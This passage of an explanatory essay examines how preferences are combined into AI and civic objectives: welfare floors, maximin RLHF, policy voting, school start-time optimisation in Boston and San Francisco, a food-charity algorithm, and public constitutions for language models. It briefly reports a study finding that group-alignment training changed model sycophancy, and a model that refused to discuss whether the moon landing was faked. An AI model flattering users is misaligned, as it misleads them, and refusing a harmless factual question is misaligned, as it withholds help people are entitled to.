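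They also prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. With a floor of 2, only the drivers need protection. Moving 10% of the time from quiet streets to fast traffic raises the drivers' utility by 1 point and lowers the population average by 0.19. Adding 0.19 to the drivers' weight raises it from 0.40 to 0.59. Fast traffic then scores 0.59 × 10 + 0.25 × 12 = 8.9, the same as quiet streets, so giving some of the time to fast traffic no longer lowers the weighted average.

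Under the weights alone, every mixture of those two programmes would score the same, so the floor determines the 20% and 80% shares. People already above their floor get no extra weight. At a floor of 4, the drivers' weight rises to 0.71 and the bus riders' to 0.66, while the residents' stays at 0.25.

The city still has to choose the level. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest, for example, that nobody should do worse than if the system chose at random, or that nobody should lose more than a set fraction of the best they could get. They also describe a rule based on "public spirit", under which people accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough. With a public-spirit parameter γ between 0 and 1, a loss is acceptable when

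(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × gain in the population average.

Switching from fast traffic to quiet streets lowers each driver's score by 10 points and raises the average by 1.9, so drivers would accept it only if γ were at least 0.84, which is a lot to expect of them.

### What floors did to real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on the preferences of the 2,387 people who annotated chatbot responses for the Community Alignment dataset. A welfare of 0 meant that a person did no better than if a coin toss had decided between each pair of responses.

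Some annotators' welfare fell below 0 under pooled training, under the model with the highest total welfare, and even under random dictatorship. Floors removed these losses by design, but they also lowered average welfare, and did so more as the floor rose towards 0. Most of this reduction came from a few annotators whose floors were hard to meet. When the researchers left one of them out, everyone else benefited. Floors probably matter less for the kidney and food choices, where people disagreed less.

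The annotators whose inclusion appeared to harm others may not have had such unusual preferences. The researchers split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much including that person helped or harmed others. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.90 for the kidney data, where people answered about 480 questions each; 0.39 for Community Alignment, with about 57 each; and 0.08 for the self-driving-car dilemmas. A floor for every individual may therefore protect some people from harms that appear only because their preferences were measured inaccurately. Floors for groups should be more reliable, since individual errors partly cancel out.

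The results depend less on the assumption that utility is linear in each feature. If people's utilities were curved, a system that assumed they were linear would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of the possible welfare, depending on the dataset.

### Training for the worst-off group

Raising the floor as far as it will go gives maximin. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied it to language models. Their method has two stages:

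1. Sort annotators into groups and fit a reward to each group. The program assigns each annotator to the reward that best predicts their answers, refits the rewards, and repeats until the groups settle.
2. Train the language model. At each step, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the model in that group's favour.

They first showed that a single reward predicts a minority's choices less accurately as the majority grows. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward correctly predicted the choices of the group that would later be the minority 70% of the time. Accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority stayed above 70% in both unequal cases.

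They then trained language models in three such tests. The table shows how often each group's simulated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Training | Test 1, groups A / B | Test 2, groups A / B | Test 3, groups A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
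| One reward, ten from A to one from B | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Worst-group training beat the lopsided single reward by 10 to 15 points for group B, without making group A worse off. But it had learned from equal numbers of people in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row, where its lead for group B is only 2 to 8 points. The tests used 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Much of the minority's gain seems to come from recruiting enough of its members, which a developer can do without changing the training method.

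*MPO* (2025) warns that worst-group training is unstable and takes a lot of computation, because it must balance competing goals and fit several rewards. Later methods skip the separate rewards and train directly on each group's comparisons, giving more weight to whichever group the model currently predicts worst. The survey *RLHF* (2025) reports that one such method narrowed the gap in prediction loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate.

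But prediction loss is a poor substitute for welfare. If a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can predict their answers better than a coin toss. The method would keep adding weight to that group without being able to help it.

### When a small group decides for everyone

Maximin ignores group size, so a tiny group can determine the result. Suppose 1% of the city are delivery riders who don't much care about the signals. Their utilities are 2 for fast traffic, 1 for bus priority and 0 for quiet streets. Without them, maximin gives 33% of the time to fast traffic, 59% to bus priority and 8% to quiet streets. Once the city counts them as a group, they are the worst off, and the software switches to 82% fast traffic and 18% bus priority. The delivery riders' utility rises from 1.25 to 1.82, while the utility of bus riders, who make up 35% of the city, falls from 6.25 to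 1.82.

The case for maximin is that some small groups really are badly off, but the delivery riders' utilities are low only because the signals hardly affect them. On the 0–1 scale, their utilities would be the same as the drivers' and including them would change nothing, but that scale also hides how much more the residents have at stake. A moderate floor seems a better compromise, because a group stops gaining influence once it reaches the minimum. The group must be able to reach the floor, so a floor of 4 would not work for people whose utility never exceeds 2.

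Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. If the city treated drivers and bus riders as a single group of "road users", the group's average benefit could be high even if the bus riders got nothing.

### Voting over whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia) avoids comparing people's utilities by having each person rank every policy the system could follow. There are infinitely many policies, so a policy's rank is the fraction of all policies that the person likes less. For the traffic signals, the policies are all the ways to divide time among three programmes. These form a triangle, and a policy's rank is the share of the triangle's area made up of policies the person likes less. Tripling a driver's utilities does not change these ranks.

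One version of the method chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest rank anyone gives it. In the traffic example, this policy gives each programme about a third of the time, and every group prefers it to about 52% of all possible divisions. Drivers get 5.1 points, bus riders 4.6 and residents 13.9. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives for everyone, no matter how many people there are or how much they disagree. When the only decision is how to divide time among three programmes, the guarantee rises to (2/3)², or about 44%.

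Another version gives groups protection in proportion to their size. If residents are 25% of the population, they can together block any policy that they all rank below 75% of the alternatives. This seems a natural answer to the problem of the delivery riders, who could block only policies that were nearly the worst for them.

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who could visit one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same share of their own best result. The index was 0.02 when the software maximised the lowest rank among the five people, 0.29 when it maximised the lowest utility and 0.44 when it maximised the sum of utilities.

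The test favoured the ranking method because the researchers multiplied each person's utilities by a random number and then judged the results on the 0–1 scale. A rule that depends on the size of utilities was bound to do badly. If larger numbers reflected larger stakes, as they do for the residents, ignoring them would be a disadvantage.

Computation is the main practical limit. Finding the policy that the most people rank first is hard even to approximate, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, situations and actions will require better algorithms. The method could suit a network of signals, but a language model has far too many possible policies for it.

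### Several rewards instead of one

A developer can also represent the disagreement instead of resolving it. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 method, which some of them helped develop, that fits a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's split on each comparison. The method does not require sorting people into groups first. For the traffic signals, it could use one reward for each group's ranking, weighted 40%, 35% and 25%. Together these would reproduce all three majorities, which no single reward can do.

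The developer still has to decide how to use the set of rewards. A chatbot could show several answers side by side, write a statement that most people would accept, pick the reward that best fits the user, or choose a reward at random each time. Random choice gives varied answers, which helps with creative writing, but it is close to random dictatorship and has the same drawbacks.

Personalisation goes further by giving each user their own reward. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers usually treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared ones and estimate the mixture from a handful of answers. Others build a model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), for example, develops rewards that reflect the views of particular countries.

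Brodkey and colleagues show how much tailoring answers to each user can achieve. Suppose half the users value only one of two answers and the other half value only the other. If every user faces the same lottery between the two answers, average utility is 0.5 whatever the probabilities. A service that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite, which raises the average to 1.

Protecting groups is harder because they overlap. A user may be both elderly and a parent but can receive only one answer. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million models. Brodkey and colleagues instead use one comparison per person to train a single policy that takes all of a user's groups into account. With enough data, the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population holds for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same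 favourite and the drift limit allows it, the group gets close to the best possible result.

The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one. If the smallest group is 1% of users, the method requires ten times as many participants as it would if that group were 10%. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group could have had 8% more average utility from its own best fixed lottery than it got from this method. Under ordinary Nash learning, it could have had 28% more.

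Personalisation has costs that such tests don't measure. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) found that training a model to match a group's opinions also changed how readily it told people what they wanted to hear on unrelated tasks. The size and direction of the change depended on the group.

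### Decisions that everyone has to share

Personalisation doesn't help with a traffic signal, because a driver and a resident can't have different programmes on the same street at the same time. It also doesn't help with allocating a kidney, which only one patient can receive. Personalisation works when the person who chooses an answer is also the one it affects, as when a chatbot adjusts its tone or explains a recipe. It doesn't work when a chatbot helps a user write a misleading advertisement, because the advertisement affects readers who had no say in it.

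For a shared service, the best protection depends on what the city knows. If it trusts its utility measurements, a floor of 4 gives bus riders more than the maximal lottery does (4.0 points against 3.2) and produces a higher population average (7.65 against 7.27), although drivers get 4.0 instead of 6.0. If it has only rankings of the three programmes, it cannot calculate a floor, and the lottery is a reasonable way to resolve the cycle.

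The city can also reduce the conflict by setting different priorities for different times of day. Residents probably care most about noise at night, and bus riders about delays in the rush hour. If the survey asks about those hours separately, the software may be able to keep streets quiet after ten in the evening and give buses priority at eight in the morning. Each group would then give up less than the daily averages suggest.

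## Showing the community the trade-offs before fixing the objective

Once a city has surveyed people and chosen a common scale and a welfare function, it has a proposed reward. Before fixing that reward, the city can change the weights slightly to see whether a different programme scores highest, and show people what the software would do.

### How far the weights can move

On the 0–1 scale, with groups weighted 40%, 35% and 25% by population, bus priority wins with 0.55, ahead of fast traffic with 0.50 and quiet streets with 0.39. Suppose the city moves five points of weight from bus riders to drivers. The scores become:

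- Fast traffic: 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55
- Bus priority: 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.525
- Quiet streets: 0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.37

Fast traffic now wins. A sensitivity test repeats this calculation for other changes and finds the smallest one that alters the result.

| Weight moves from | To | Points needed | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus riders | Drivers | 3.3 | Fast traffic |
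| Bus riders | Residents | 3.6 | Fast traffic |
| Drivers | Residents | 10.7 | Quiet streets |
| Residents | Drivers | No shift is enough | None |

As the last row shows, bus priority would still win, by 0.675 to 0.65, even if the city gave all of the residents' weight to drivers. But shifting just over three percentage points of weight away from the bus riders would change the winner. The city should therefore take most care in estimating the bus riders' share, which a random sample of 1,000 people would measure only to within about three points.

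The test should also list what each group gets. At the point where fast traffic overtakes bus priority, the two totals are equal, so the choice would look like a tie in a report that gave only totals. But switching from bus priority to fast traffic would take bus riders from their best outcome to their worst.

Developers can test language models in a similar way. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) scores models on criteria that members of the public wrote. If some people think a criterion is inappropriate, the paper suggests removing it or reducing its weight, then checking whether the models' ranking changes.

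### Boston's new school timetable

A sensitivity test shows which disagreements matter, but people also need to see how a proposal would affect them. Many families in Boston learned too late how one would affect them.

School districts often stagger start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) treats the choice of times as an optimisation problem that combines transport costs with other aims. In Boston in 2017, these aims included later starts for teenagers and fewer late finishes for young children. Because schools shared buses, a later start for one school could mean an earlier start for another.

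According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the district's consultation reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. But the district had not effectively explained how the new times would change students' days, and families could not try out the model.

In December 2017, the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for the plan, and the district released a schedule that changed the start times of most of its 125 schools. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*, parents and students objected that start times at elementary schools might shift by as much as two hours and that many more children, some only four years old, would start as early as 7:15. They wrote that this would be an inconvenience for some parents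 and a severe hardship for others. The district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote, according to an article from the business school UVA Darden.

K-12 Dive quotes Dimitris Bertsimas, one of the designers, as saying that people find it hard to see the big picture when their own children are worse off. That is probably true, but those parents may also have had information that the model lacked, such as when they had to be at work. Still, the protests don't show that most families opposed the plan, because people who expected to lose had more reason to complain than those who expected to gain.

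The district kept working with the researchers on bus routes, where their earlier project had taken 50 buses off the road. Changing routes may have caused less trouble because it can save money without making a particular family get up two hours earlier.

### San Francisco's shortlist

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston designers, for help with its start times. California had passed a law that barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022.

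This time the researchers looked for schedules that were good enough instead of a single best one. A simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed more than a septillion (10²⁴) possibilities to a few thousand reasonable schedules. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints and see the best schedules that met them.

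By April 2021 the district had chosen a schedule in which each school starts at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the paper by Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, reports that the new schedule covered all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year in transport costs. The schedule also aligned dismissal times at many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together.

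The same approach could help with the traffic signals. Suppose the council asks to see different ways of dividing time among the programmes that score at least 90% of the maximum. Here are three of them:

| Time on fast / bus / quiet (%) | Utility of drivers / bus riders / residents | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.50 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.550 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.500 |
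| 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.503 |

A council might well prefer the third row, which scores about 9% less than bus priority alone but leaves no group below 0.32. Software that maximised the score would never choose it. Looking at a range of near-optimal options lets the council consider fairness without first expressing it as a formula.

Exploring options also suits the way people think about such choices. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses San Francisco's problem to test AI agents that help people explore schedules. It gives the example of a parent who wants a school to start no earlier than 8:30 but doesn't want to change too much for everyone else. Few parents could turn those wishes into weights. Parents also need help finding the schedules worth considering, since even the paper's simplified version, with 10 schools and three start times, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules.

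### What the two cities can show

A 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff seems to support San Francisco's approach. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the survey covered elementary school families and staff, and that a majority approved of the changes. This group had more reason to object than others, because under the state law only schools for younger children could start at 7:50.

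Support was not overwhelming, though. A student poster from Georgia Tech (2023) analyses 6,304 survey responses, of which 531 were blank, and reports an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5. The average was 3.41 for Asian families, 2.98 for African American families and 2.90 for American Indian or Alaskan Native families. The poster's reweighting suggested that the sample represented the district. If these responses come from the same survey, fewer than a quarter of the people it covered replied.

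It is tempting to conclude that San Francisco succeeded because it showed people the options first, but the two cases differed in several other ways:

- San Francisco had to change its times by law, while Boston could keep its old ones.
- San Francisco's schools were teaching online when the district chose the schedule, so families' routines had already been disrupted.
- The San Francisco survey came a year after the change, when people had had time to adapt. Boston's families were reacting to a proposal, and some might have come to like it.

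It is also unclear how much the public took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents and principals among the users of San Francisco's tools, but the researchers' own abstract mentions only policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, the case is better evidence for giving decision-makers good tools than for public participation.

A later exercise in the same district went badly. In 2024, while planning school closures, the district asked parents to divide 12 imaginary coins among baskets with labels such as "equity". The news site Mission Local criticised the survey as anything but straightforward. Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco's *Data Talk* complained that the district had concentrated on its formula and seemingly discarded more useful conversations from dozens of town-hall meetings. Any method might have met opposition, because closing a school is more painful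 than changing its hours, but this survey gave parents no way of knowing which schools would close as a result of their choices.

### A model of each person's priorities

The charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. Its dispatchers used to choose the recipients themselves, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. This was partly because dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had staff, recipients, volunteers and donors build an algorithm to recommend recipients. (The food-donation choices in the welfare tests described earlier came from this project.)

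Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since their last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features to each person's answers. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rules.

Fifteen people then compared their fitted model with their written rules, without being told which was which, and ten chose the fitted model. One recipient chose his written rules because he thought policy should follow from principles instead of individual cases, even though the rules predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. A staff member found that her written rules favoured poorer areas, while her answers to the comparisons emphasised travel time. A sensitivity test should therefore cover how people are asked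 as well as the weights.

For each donation, 23 personal models ranked the available organisations, and the Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors put themselves last or joint last. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the vote.

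Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality in the number of donations with the Gini index, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the bottom half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

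The staff had feared that spreading donations more evenly would mean longer journeys, but in this simulation they became shorter. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm's distribution was fairly close to the most equal one possible. But the simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

In interviews, all the participants said that involving several groups had increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity. Eight also came to see the charity more favourably, in some cases because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The staff learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed. But the study had no comparison group, and one donor trusted the algorithm partly because he had got to know the researchers, which would not be possible in a large city.

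One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair. She had learned something true about the staff's priorities, so her reaction is not a failure of the method. If organisers judge a consultation only by whether trust rises, they will have a reason to hide such differences in priorities.

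The software shows the dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them, but the dispatcher makes the final decision. Almost all the participants were glad that a person would decide. A dispatcher may know something the software doesn't, for example that someone at one organisation bakes peach pies.

### Agreement across opinion groups

A language model has too many possible answers for the public to choose among them directly, but people can vote on general principles. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public for a constitution instead of using only the one written by the AI company Anthropic.

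The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable statements, which left 275.

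Polis sorts people into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and in this case it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. It then scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

Suppose one group contains two thirds of the people and the other a third.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
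|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 65% | 87% | 0.64 |
| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statement A is slightly more popular overall, but B scores higher because both groups like it. The score is the Nash product of the groups' levels of agreement, regardless of group size. The researchers' cut-off was effectively 0.723, so only B would have been included in the constitution.

The number of groups affects whether a statement passes the cut-off. If Polis had found three groups and 86% of each had agreed with B, B would have scored 0.86³ = 0.64 and missed the cut-off with the same support. The researchers, not the public, chose the cut-off. They set it so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought this would make training more likely to work.

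The formula can reject a statement that most people support, as it does with A, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to object that the process is a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects opinion groups better than it protects small minorities within them. Suppose 5% of the population rejected a statement and everyone else agreed with it. Even if the 5% all belonged to the smaller group, the statement would score 0.85 and easily pass.

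The formula also identifies common ground but doesn't settle conflicts. In the traffic example, if each person agreed only with running their own favourite programme, every programme would score 0. Huang and colleagues note that their constitution has no rule for when two principles conflict, so the model has to make that trade-off itself.

To see what the public's principles changed, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and scored about the same in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained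 the evidence, whereas the other model refused to answer.

These differences fit the public's principles, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Participants voted on principles without seeing examples of how a model would apply them. The researchers decided which statements to remove, how to merge similar ones and how to reword them for training, so they had considerable influence over the final list.

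### OpenAI's consultations

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI wanted to know how well these preferences matched its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI had trained that model on data related to human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect this training more than the Spec. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

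Researchers and AI models then drafted changes to the Spec, focusing on preferences that participants shared. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of these changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the company OwnYourAI, the Spec now makes clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, but OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica.

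OpenAI did not simply follow the participants' views, because they had judged each prompt on its own and had not necessarily considered wider effects, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. But it did not ask them about the final changes, so it could not be sure it had understood what they wanted. It also left disagreements among participants for future research.

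The *CoVal* dataset, which OpenAI released in January 2026, gives more detail on those disagreements by recording what the same participants thought a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. They rated each criterion from −10 to 10, and many added criteria of their own. The full version covers 986 prompts and contains about 15,000 criteria, some of which contradict each other.

To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets. Each criterion counts for

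(average rating) × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4),

and they divide the total by the highest achievable score. If one person rates a criterion at 8, it counts for 8. If 16 people give another an average of 5, it counts for 5 × 2 = 10. Multiplying by the number of people instead would have made the second count for 80. The choice of exponent therefore has a large effect on how much influence one person's idea has, and the researchers made that choice.

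A simpler version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict and counts them equally. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

In a follow-up test with 982 people, individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed more often with the crowd's combined ranking, on about three quarters of the pairs. That ranking averaged the positions people gave each response, which amounts to a Borda count.

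Hitzig and colleagues accept that when people disagree, any single score reflects a particular compromise, and they recommend reporting results for different weightings or groups. They present *CoVal* mainly as a measurement and research tool, so it does not give the public control over a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, but the company still decides what to change.

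### Whether consultation makes the weights legitimate

Critics worry that such exercises can make an organisation's own choices look like the public's. In the traffic example, suppose nearly everyone surveyed agrees that the city should consider all three groups. The council then sets the weights at 45% for drivers, 30% for bus riders and 25% for residents, and the software runs fast traffic. The council can truthfully say that its objective respects the survey, even though its own choice of weights decided the outcome. Weights of 40%, 35% and 25% would also have respected the survey, but they lead to bus priority.

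Huang and colleagues say they took seriously the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy, and they avoid claiming that their participants represent the will of the American public. They also warn that their method could distract people from company decisions that it gives them no say in. OpenAI admits that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

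One reply is that the usual alternative is worse, because without consultation a company writes the principles itself or leaves them to the unexplained judgements of hired annotators. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, despite its objection about majority rule, argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than those judgements. Huang and colleagues published their data and the code that turned votes into principles, so anyone can check how a different cut-off would have changed the list.

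Another reply, for which Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, is that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair process. Everyone in their experiment had an equal opportunity to propose statements and vote. This is a good defence of the voting, but it does not cover the choices the researchers made before and after it.

A consultation can be worthwhile even if the organisation does not follow every vote. The food charity's participants wanted a dispatcher to make the final decision, and OpenAI had safety concerns that its survey did not cover. But an organisation that keeps the final say should explain why when it departs from what people asked for, and should describe the public's role accurately. In most of these projects, it would be accurate to say that residents advised the organisation, but not that they chose the weights.

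A city that wants to make a stronger claim could announce before the survey which decisions are open and who will make them. It could then show people the finished proposal, the sensitivity test and several near-optimal alternatives, and let them object before the council votes. Boston's families saw the consequences too late to object before the decision, and the American transplant network opened public comment on its new lung weights only after they had taken effect.
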